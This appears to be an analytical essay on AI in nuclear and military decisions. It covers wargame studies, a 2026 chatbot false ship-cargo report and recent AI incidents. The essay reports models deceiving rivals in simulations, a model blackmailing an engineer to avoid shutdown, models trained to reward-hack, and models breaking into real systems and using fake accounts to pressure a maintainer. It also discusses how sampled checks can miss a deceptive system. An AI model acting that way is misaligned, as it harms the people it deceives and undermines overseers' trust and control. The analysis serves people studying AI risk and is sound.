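One scenario tested how the models treated an intelligence warning. Intelligence agencies reported with high confidence that the opponent was in the final stages of preparing a massive nuclear strike, and the player was told that the side that struck first would probably survive. But State Alpha's general briefing rated its intelligence on the opponent as only "moderate with significant gaps". Claude, playing Alpha, noted this caveat and reasoned that acting on flawed intelligence could cause the war it wanted to prevent. It began by returning its forces to their starting positions and eventually won. In another game, Gemini played Alpha and launched a full nuclear war on turn 4, saying that the time for a preemptive strike was running out. Its rival had already used nuclear weapons by then, so Gemini was not responding to the warning alone. Still, the two games suggest that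 an official who asked a model whether to trust a warning could get very different advice depending on the model.

### Prompts, rules and sample size

Critics of the study can point to its prompts. The prompt for the nuclear first-strike scenario stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action". The regime-survival prompt mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons, but also included the statement that, with the nation facing annihilation, "all options must be considered". A model that then used nuclear weapons may simply have been doing what the prompt suggested. The briefing also described State Beta's leader as unpredictable and cunning, so when a model in that role called its unpredictability an asset, it was partly repeating its instructions.

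Payne answers a version of this criticism in the paper. He argues that some historical framing is useful because it lets models draw on what they know, and that if the framing had determined the outcome, the models would have behaved alike. They behaved very differently, and each was consistent whichever country it led. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a scenario about alliances, for example, neither side went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the prompts could still have made all three more violent.

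League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, give a stronger reason to suspect that the escalation came from the game. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players manage a border crisis between two nuclear powers. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, that side also received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

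This suggests that models escalate because a game tells them to win, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so League and Dawson cannot tell which difference from Payne's design made their games more peaceful. To find out, they propose running a few hundred games with a single model, varying the objective and the kind of move separately.

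The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions why Payne included accidents in the study and how he interpreted them. Its mocking title refers to the study's count of two accidental nuclear wars and one deliberate one. Accidents are realistic in a crisis, but they make it harder to tell what the models chose.

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. His most striking result is that GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. If its six wins had been scattered at random over the 12 games, the chance of all six falling among the eight with deadlines would be 28 in 924, or about 3%. The pattern is therefore probably not just luck, although a researcher who looks at many patterns will find some this unlikely by chance. The deadlines also came with particular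 stories, such as a coup or an imminent attack. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories, but he thinks the effect was too consistent across scenarios to come from the stories.

### Earlier and later simulations

In 2024, Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, worked on a similar study, led by Juan-Pablo Rivera, in which language models ran eight countries at once. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the models chose from 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis, which began from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All of them were prone to sudden escalation, even from the neutral start, and they occasionally used nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that Payne's alarming scenarios don't fully explain the escalation in that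 study, although these models also chose from a fixed list.

Schneider was also an author of a 2024 study, led by Max Lamparth, that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the study's finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". The comparison with people is valuable because Payne's study has no human players, so it cannot show whether officials given the same briefings, rules and deadlines would have been more restrained.

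Payne added the separation of signals from actions, in games long enough for reputations to form. In later work, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* notes that all of his games were in English and asks whether the associations of another language, such as Japanese, could make a model more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control.

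### Whether officials can learn from such games

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so officials have very little evidence of how one might develop. Human wargames are expensive, and experts can play only a few. Models can play hundreds in a few hours and write down their reasons each time. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that such systems could help leaders see where escalation tends to get out of control and where they can contain it. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, also sees a use for AI in understanding how conflicts escalate, but rules out letting a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

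Some institutions are already trying models as opponents for human players. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise that tested an AI-powered adversary in a simulated conflict between Russia and NATO allies in the Arctic. The aim was to see whether the AI could pursue consistent goals over several turns, stay within limits on escalation, and behave in ways experts would find realistic.

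In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) doubt that games between models reveal much about human wars. They think that wargames are useful because they show how people reason under pressure, and that a game without people mostly shows how models behave. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, suggest how an enemy might respond, and analyze the notes afterwards.

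League and Dawson reply that if officials are going to take advice from models, then how models behave is worth studying for its own sake. That seems right, especially for deception. But they also report that in their games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the simulated world, apparently because the model was repeating history. Running such a game a thousand times would produce an invasion every time without showing how likely one was. Officials could use these games to find possibilities they had overlooked, but should not read the 95% as the chance that a real crisis would turn nuclear.

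### The WOPR and Skynet in the headlines

Payne took the title of his short account, *Shall we play a game?*, from a line the computer uses in *WarGames*. On his blog, he added the subtitle "My AI nuclear simulation is out now, and it's a WOPR," a reference to that computer. Both the WOPR and Payne's models play at nuclear war. The WOPR gives up once it learns that nobody can win, but his models never conceded anything.

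Journalists preferred a different film, *The Terminator*. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* called the results "Skynet-level aggressive". Axios didn't refer to a film. It led with the nuclear weapons and reported further down that Payne was surprised by how easily the models "grasped the potential of deception". Even Panda and Reddie, who complain about the headlines, took their title from HAL's refusal to open the pod bay doors. A reader who saw only the headlines would have learned that AI is violent but might have missed the finding about deception, which bears on whether to believe a machine's report.

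### Do models learn deceit from stories?

Language models learn from human writing, including stories about treacherous computers. Such stories could therefore change how military AI behaves, even if they do not change what anyone believes about it.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested part of this idea at Anthropic. Earlier research had put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and models from several companies sometimes blackmailed him. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's safety training, mostly ordinary conversations, had not prepared it for such situations. They think it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in that story to do. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name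 other than Claude.

The researchers then trained a model on new, clearly fictional stories in which an AI behaves according to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. The model misbehaved significantly less in the dilemmas, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a larger experiment, a mixture of such stories and documents about the principles reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories that showed an AI coping well with difficult situations, many of them ordinary conversations, reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

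This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's conduct, but training Claude to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas was more efficient. With much less text, it reduced average misconduct from 22% to about 1% on three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. Framing someone requires deception, but a blackmailer can be truthful, so the lower scores do not measure how much more honest the model became. None of the tests required the model to report accurately to someone about to make a military decision.

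The claim that science fiction caused the bad behavior is only a hypothesis. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories", but they did not test this by removing such stories from its original training. The new stories could have helped whether the problem came from novels, news articles about dangerous AI or thrillers about human blackmailers. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), makes the link sound firmer than the article's text, which quotes Anthropic blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil", a category that includes much more than fiction.

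Two other studies added text about badly behaved AI to the training data. Hu, Wright and colleagues (*Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, 2025) trained models on invented documents that discussed AI cheating to get high scores without demonstrating it. Documents claiming that Claude cheats made cheating more common, although further training removed the most severe behavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained small models from the beginning with different amounts of text about AI. More documents about misaligned AI led to more misaligned behavior, and more documents about well-behaved AI reduced it from 45% to 9%. These experiments show the harmful effect directly, which the Anthropic stories could not. But neither isolated the effect of novels or film scripts, so they support a link to writing about AI in general more than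 to fiction.

Fiction about AI is an even less likely explanation for the deception in Payne's games. His models played human leaders with biographies and political worries, so the obvious examples to follow were presidents and generals. Panda and Reddie point out that the best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and that there is much less writing about how to accept defeat. A model could learn from that literature to cultivate a reputation and then exploit it, without having read any fiction about AI.

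The blackmail test is much closer to HAL's situation, because the model is told that it is an AI and that people plan to switch it off. If stories about computers affect a military system's honesty, the effect is more likely to appear when officials are about to replace the system and ask it whether its reports are reliable than when they ask it to assess a ship.

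## The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, a chatbot used by an American military analyst misled the military. Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode for CNN on September 18. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the chatbot was pursuing a goal, as Payne's models were when they misled their rivals to win a game. The episode is relevant to the last two of the four links, because officers relied on a machine-made assessment and came close to an armed operation that could have widened a war.

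### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The United States was at war with Iran at the time. Special Operations Command Pacific, which oversees American special forces in Asia and the Pacific, had intelligence about the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. One of its analysts asked an AI chatbot about it. According to CNN, as quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence in government holdings". Open-source intelligence is public material such as shipping records, and signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications. The chatbot concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

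According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst did not notice that this was false. The analyst used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders treated it as accurate and planned to intercept the ship. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

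The false identification looks like an error. The chatbot may have lacked the facts and produced a plausible answer, or it may have agreed with a suspicion in the analyst's question. Agreement would be more likely if the analyst asked "Could these be centrifuge parts?" rather than "What is this ship carrying?", but the published accounts do not give the wording.

They do not name the chatbot either. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in the Iran war, through a Palantir platform called the Maven Smart System. But Central Command runs American operations in the Middle East. The analyst worked for a command in the Pacific and may have used a different chatbot.

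### What CNN's sources support

CNN relied on four unnamed sources for the episode as a whole, but on fewer for some of the details. The table is based on the long extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
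| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

Dozens of articles repeat CNN's story, but they add no evidence, just as a second program adds none if it only reads the first one's output. Some of CNN's sources may also be officials who think the Pentagon is adopting AI too fast, and a frightening story would help their case. Even so, the evidence is much better than for the 2023 drone story, which the Air Force denied and its only known source withdrew.

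The ship story drew no such denial when it was published. Raw Story reported that Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon declined to comment, but Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, wrote for the shipping site gCaptain that they did not respond. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the AFP report that ran as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Silence is weak evidence that the story is true, because the Pentagon might refuse to discuss a secret operation whether or not the report was accurate.

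The timing was politically awkward. Xi Jinping was due in Washington on September 24, and he and President Trump were expected to discuss AI. On the day CNN published its story, Trump announced that he would bar the network's reporters from the White House. Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’: Backlash erupts after false report ‘almost started a war’* (2026) describes a post in which the CNN anchor Jake Tapper appeared to connect the two events, but the post is not evidence of Trump's reasons.

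Accounts differ on who found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst. In CNN's text, that analyst had put together the report and officials "dug deeper" into it, so The Jerusalem Post probably credited the wrong person. Schuler and The Maritime Executive both credit officials. The difference affects the lesson, because an analyst can catch a mistake in time just by being careful, while officials can do so only if they are given the time and access to check what a finished report is based on.

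It is also unclear what "entirely false" means. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and no account mentions an inspection. The officials may have known the real cargo from other intelligence, or they may have rechecked the evidence and found that it did not support the chatbot's conclusion. That finding would be enough to stop an operation, but it would not prove the claim false.

How close the two countries came to war is a matter of judgment. China could have treated an armed boarding as an attack, and the United States was already fighting in the region. But the boarding would have had to lead to a fight, and the fight to a wider war. The Maritime Executive is more restrained than CNN's source, saying that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident.

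There is a partial precedent. The blog post *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that American special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean in late 2025, seized Chinese-made components that officials believed were bound for Iran's missile program, and let the ship go. No war followed, but the United States and Iran were not yet in the 2026 war, and the troops apparently found what they were looking for. Boarding a Chinese ship on a false accusation would have given Beijing a much stronger grievance.

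### How an ordinary format hid the chatbot

Schuler writes that the report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers have good reasons to take such a format seriously, because it implies that an analyst has done the work that ODNI's standards require. Writing a convincing report without doing this work was once hard, but a language model can do it in seconds.

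As a hypothetical example, suppose that analysts properly check the evidence for 900 of every 1,000 reports. Before AI, 95% of the checked reports and 20% of the unchecked ones look right. That makes 855 checked reports and 20 unchecked ones, so a report that looks right has a 98% chance of resting on checked evidence. If AI makes 95% of the unchecked reports look right too, their number rises from 20 to 95 and the chance falls to 90%. An officer could have assumed 90% without reading the report, so its format no longer helps to show whether analysts checked the evidence.

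The mixture of sources probably made the report more persuasive, because a reader who learns that a finding draws on both shipping data and secret intercepts may think that each independently confirms it. The chatbot's conclusion may have appeared in neither. Secrecy also makes such a report harder to check, since many readers cannot look up the intercepts. Correct details, such as the ship's name and route, may also have made the report more credible, as correct details did for the chatbot in Lit and colleagues' experiment.

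A label might have helped, though ODNI's rule on disclosing the use of AI may not have applied to Special Operations Command Pacific, which is a military command. A bare "made with AI" label would have been of limited use, because the analyst used AI both to identify the cargo and to format the report, and only the first use was dangerous. As more analysts use AI for routine drafting, officers will see the label on nearly everything and start to ignore it. They would learn more from a note beside the crucial sentence saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo and no person had confirmed it.

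The missing information also limits how films could have influenced this case. The officers who received the report apparently did not know that a chatbot was behind it, so even an officer convinced by *2001* that computers lie would have had no reason to apply that belief. Only the analyst is known to have had a choice about whether to believe a machine. The accounts do not show whether the analyst trusted the chatbot or used its answer without much trust, as some of Lit and colleagues' participants did.

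### The checks that failed and the one that worked

People were in charge at every step. An analyst asked the question and sent the report, commanders planned the operation, and military personnel would have carried it out. Even if the boarding had gone ahead, the episode would have been compatible with most pledges of human control. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, as Schuler lists them, also required systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel to exercise appropriate judgment in using them.

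The analyst had the first chance to catch the mistake, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest. This is the easiest kind of check, but automation bias makes it unreliable, and someone who asks a chatbot to save time has a reason to skip it. A supervisor may or may not have read the report before it circulated. The commanders who received it accepted it, and they were probably far from its author, because a command in the Pacific had produced a report about a ship in Central Command's region.

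Because such cargo is rare, an officer had reason to doubt the report even without seeing the intercepts. If one ship in 10,000 carried nuclear weapons parts, and the chatbot were as accurate as the honest system in the earlier example, a flagged ship would have only about a 0.2% chance of carrying them. The analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would raise that chance. Still, an officer needs to know more about the evidence for a claim this unlikely than for a routine one.

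The error was found in a closer look at the intelligence just before the operation, but the accounts do not make clear what prompted that look. The system worked as intended, although late and at some expense, if officials always go back to the underlying intelligence before a boarding, but the military was lucky if one officer just happened to be curious. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before.

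In another case from the Iran war, no check caught the error in time. American forces struck a school after Central Command produced coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school, according to preliminary findings reported by Air Force Times. Software had generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. A central question in the inquiries was whether a human had verified the coordinates for this strike, and there was still no official explanation when the article appeared. The error seems to have come from old data rather than a chatbot's invention, but a person who checked the target against current information might have caught either kind of error.

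According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, John Shanahan, a former general who had earlier told Congress that military AI was real and not science fiction, sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it. A rule requiring human verification may therefore change little without people who have the training and time to do it.

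### The January strategy and the missing standard

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wanted an "AI-first" military, released an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy in January 2026, a few months before the episode. The strategy covers AI for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. It also includes a project to turn intelligence into military capability faster. According to a memo quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the department's three million military and civilian staff would get access to leading AI models for both secret and unclassified work. In his speech, Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers".

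Officials justify the hurry by arguing that AI speeds up decisions about which targets to strike and which forces to move, and that the United States must not be slower than China in a future war. There is also far more raw intelligence than people can read, as General Cotton pointed out when he argued for AI at Strategic Command.

The rules for checking the results did not keep pace. CNN found that parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different orders and safety standards, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Brittiney V, whose post mixes CNN's reporting with guesswork, quotes some of CNN's unnamed sources. A former senior official called the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Another source complained that AI lets people "get to a bad idea faster". A third said there was "no real guidance"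 on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

Some variety in the rules is sensible, because a budget office and a targeting cell have different needs. But commands share reports, so the officer who acts on one may know nothing about the rules its author followed. A short set of minimum rules for all commands would address this better than one long rulebook. It could require, for example, that a second person read the original sources before anyone uses force on the basis of an AI-supplied claim.

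The only evidence that the strategy caused the false report is that the strategy came first. No account shows that the analyst used a tool the strategy had supplied, or that an earlier rule would have prevented its use. Intelligence agencies had also been using generative AI for years. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the agencies thought it should be treated as a "crazy, drunk friend". The strategy probably made such episodes more likely by encouraging many more people to experiment with sensitive material, which would be a fair criticism even if this analyst would have used a chatbot anyway.

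### Coverage with hardly any films

Journalists and editors had compared both the 2023 drone story and Payne's games to Skynet. The reports of the ship episode by Schuler, The Straits Times, The Maritime Executive and Raw Story do not mention HAL, Skynet or any film. The closest thing to a reference is on Slashdot, a technology news site that gives each story a joking department name. It filed this one "from the war-games dept.", which could refer to the film *WarGames* or to military exercises.

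*WarGames* would have been an apt comparison. In both cases, a computer gives officers false information, they prepare to act on it, and somebody checks outside the system just in time. Perhaps editors did not think of the film because a chatbot that misreads a cargo list has no voice, weapon or plan of its own. If so, people may recognize a film's warning only when the machine behaves like a character, which would make such warnings least useful for ordinary office software.

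The coverage did connect the episode to fears of rogue AI in other ways. The AFP report moved from the ship to Anthropic employees who had warned that AI could kill everyone, without explaining the connection. A reader could easily have taken the chatbot's mistake for an early sign of a machine escaping control. In October, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an article on why AI could start a nuclear war without evil intent, but illustrated it with a huge blue robotic hand pointing at a person behind a desk.

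Several people who commented that day blamed humans. Patty Nieberg, a reporter for the military news site Task & Purpose, wrote that AI "won't directly kill us yet" and that the danger was people "too lazy to check". Travis Akers, a retired Navy intelligence officer, called the Pentagon "an absolute wreck". The posts, collected by Raw Story, are not a representative sample of public opinion, but they show that some readers blamed carelessness rather than a deceptive AI.

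### Malice or error

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in The Intercept ten days after CNN's story, Biddle (2026) complained that the technology industry, politicians and the media were preoccupied with rogue AI and paid little attention to the Defense Department. During internal tests that summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks, which many observers saw as a sign that computers could have "bad intentions". Biddle compared the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it, a dangerous failure but not a malicious one.

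He also considers the danger shown by the ship episode more concrete than the danger that AI will end humanity. Those who fear human extinction are vague, in his view, about how AI would cause it, and talk about new biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. In the ship episode, a language model produced a false claim "under direct human supervision", and two nuclear powers came close to a confrontation.

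The proposals of that summer support his complaint about priorities. He mentions a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development. A kill switch would not have stopped the false report, because the chatbot had already produced its output before the aircraft took off. Analysts could still have used existing chatbots after a halt to development.

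Biddle is less convincing when he writes that the episode could have led to human extinction. That would have required a boarding, a fight, a war, a nuclear exchange and the death of everyone on Earth, and the last steps are at least as uncertain as those in the scenarios he criticizes. The words "and No One Seems to Care" in his headline are also exaggerated, since news organizations in several countries had covered the story within a day.

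Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, focus more on human psychology. They argue that current systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation, and overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis. Slovic is a psychologist known for his work on psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. A system that reduces a planned strike to a table of estimated deaths could plausibly strengthen this tendency, even if every figure were correct.

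The ship episode fits part of their argument. Officers accepted a claim that came in a familiar form, and AI probably shortened the time between a question and a finished report. There is no sign that too much information overwhelmed anyone. If anything, the commanders had too little, because they did not know how the analyst reached the conclusion.

People who take AI's intentions seriously can point to the same break-ins that Biddle discusses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but somebody had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet, so Biddle is right that human error played a part. However, Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks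 recklessly, which is unlike anything a missile does when it goes off course. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute came closer to deceit. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not reduce the rate of attacks. Using fake accounts is deception in the narrow sense because it makes someone believe that one machine's requests come from several people. Anthropic itself called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

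The model had a task, and misleading a person helped with it. This is relevant to military intelligence whether or not the model hated anyone, because an analyst's chatbot also has a task, and Payne's games had already shown that models can exploit what somebody else expects. The warnings from AI company staff are weaker evidence. Biddle quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, and Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI exterminates humanity at over 10%. They know the technology well, but they are making forecasts about future systems, which are of little use in judging whether a chatbot would mislead an analyst today.

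So far, the record in military intelligence supports Biddle, and Slovic and Lin. CNN's sources described several AI errors, and there is no publicly known case of a system deceiving its own commanders to pursue a goal. Anyone with a limited number of trained reviewers should plan first for hallucinations and stale data. The July test is still a good reason not to call deceptive AI imaginary, particularly since successful deception would not appear in the record.

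The two dangers also call for somewhat different checks. Suppose a command produces 10,000 AI-supported reports and has people verify a random 2% of them. If 5% of all the reports contain errors, the 200 checks will find about ten, enough to reveal the problem. But if the system lies in only one report, when the stakes are highest, there is only a 2% chance that anyone will check it. Suppose the command instead verifies the 20 reports that could lead to the use of force. This requires a tenth as many checks and covers the one lie and any errors in those 20 reports, but it misses errors in the routine ones.

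The officials who stopped the boarding made a check of this second kind, which would have worked equally well if the chatbot had been lying. They could do it because the intelligence behind the report existed separately from the chatbot's account of it. If an AI system also selects which intercepts and records reviewers see, they may find nothing wrong with a false report because they never saw the evidence against it.
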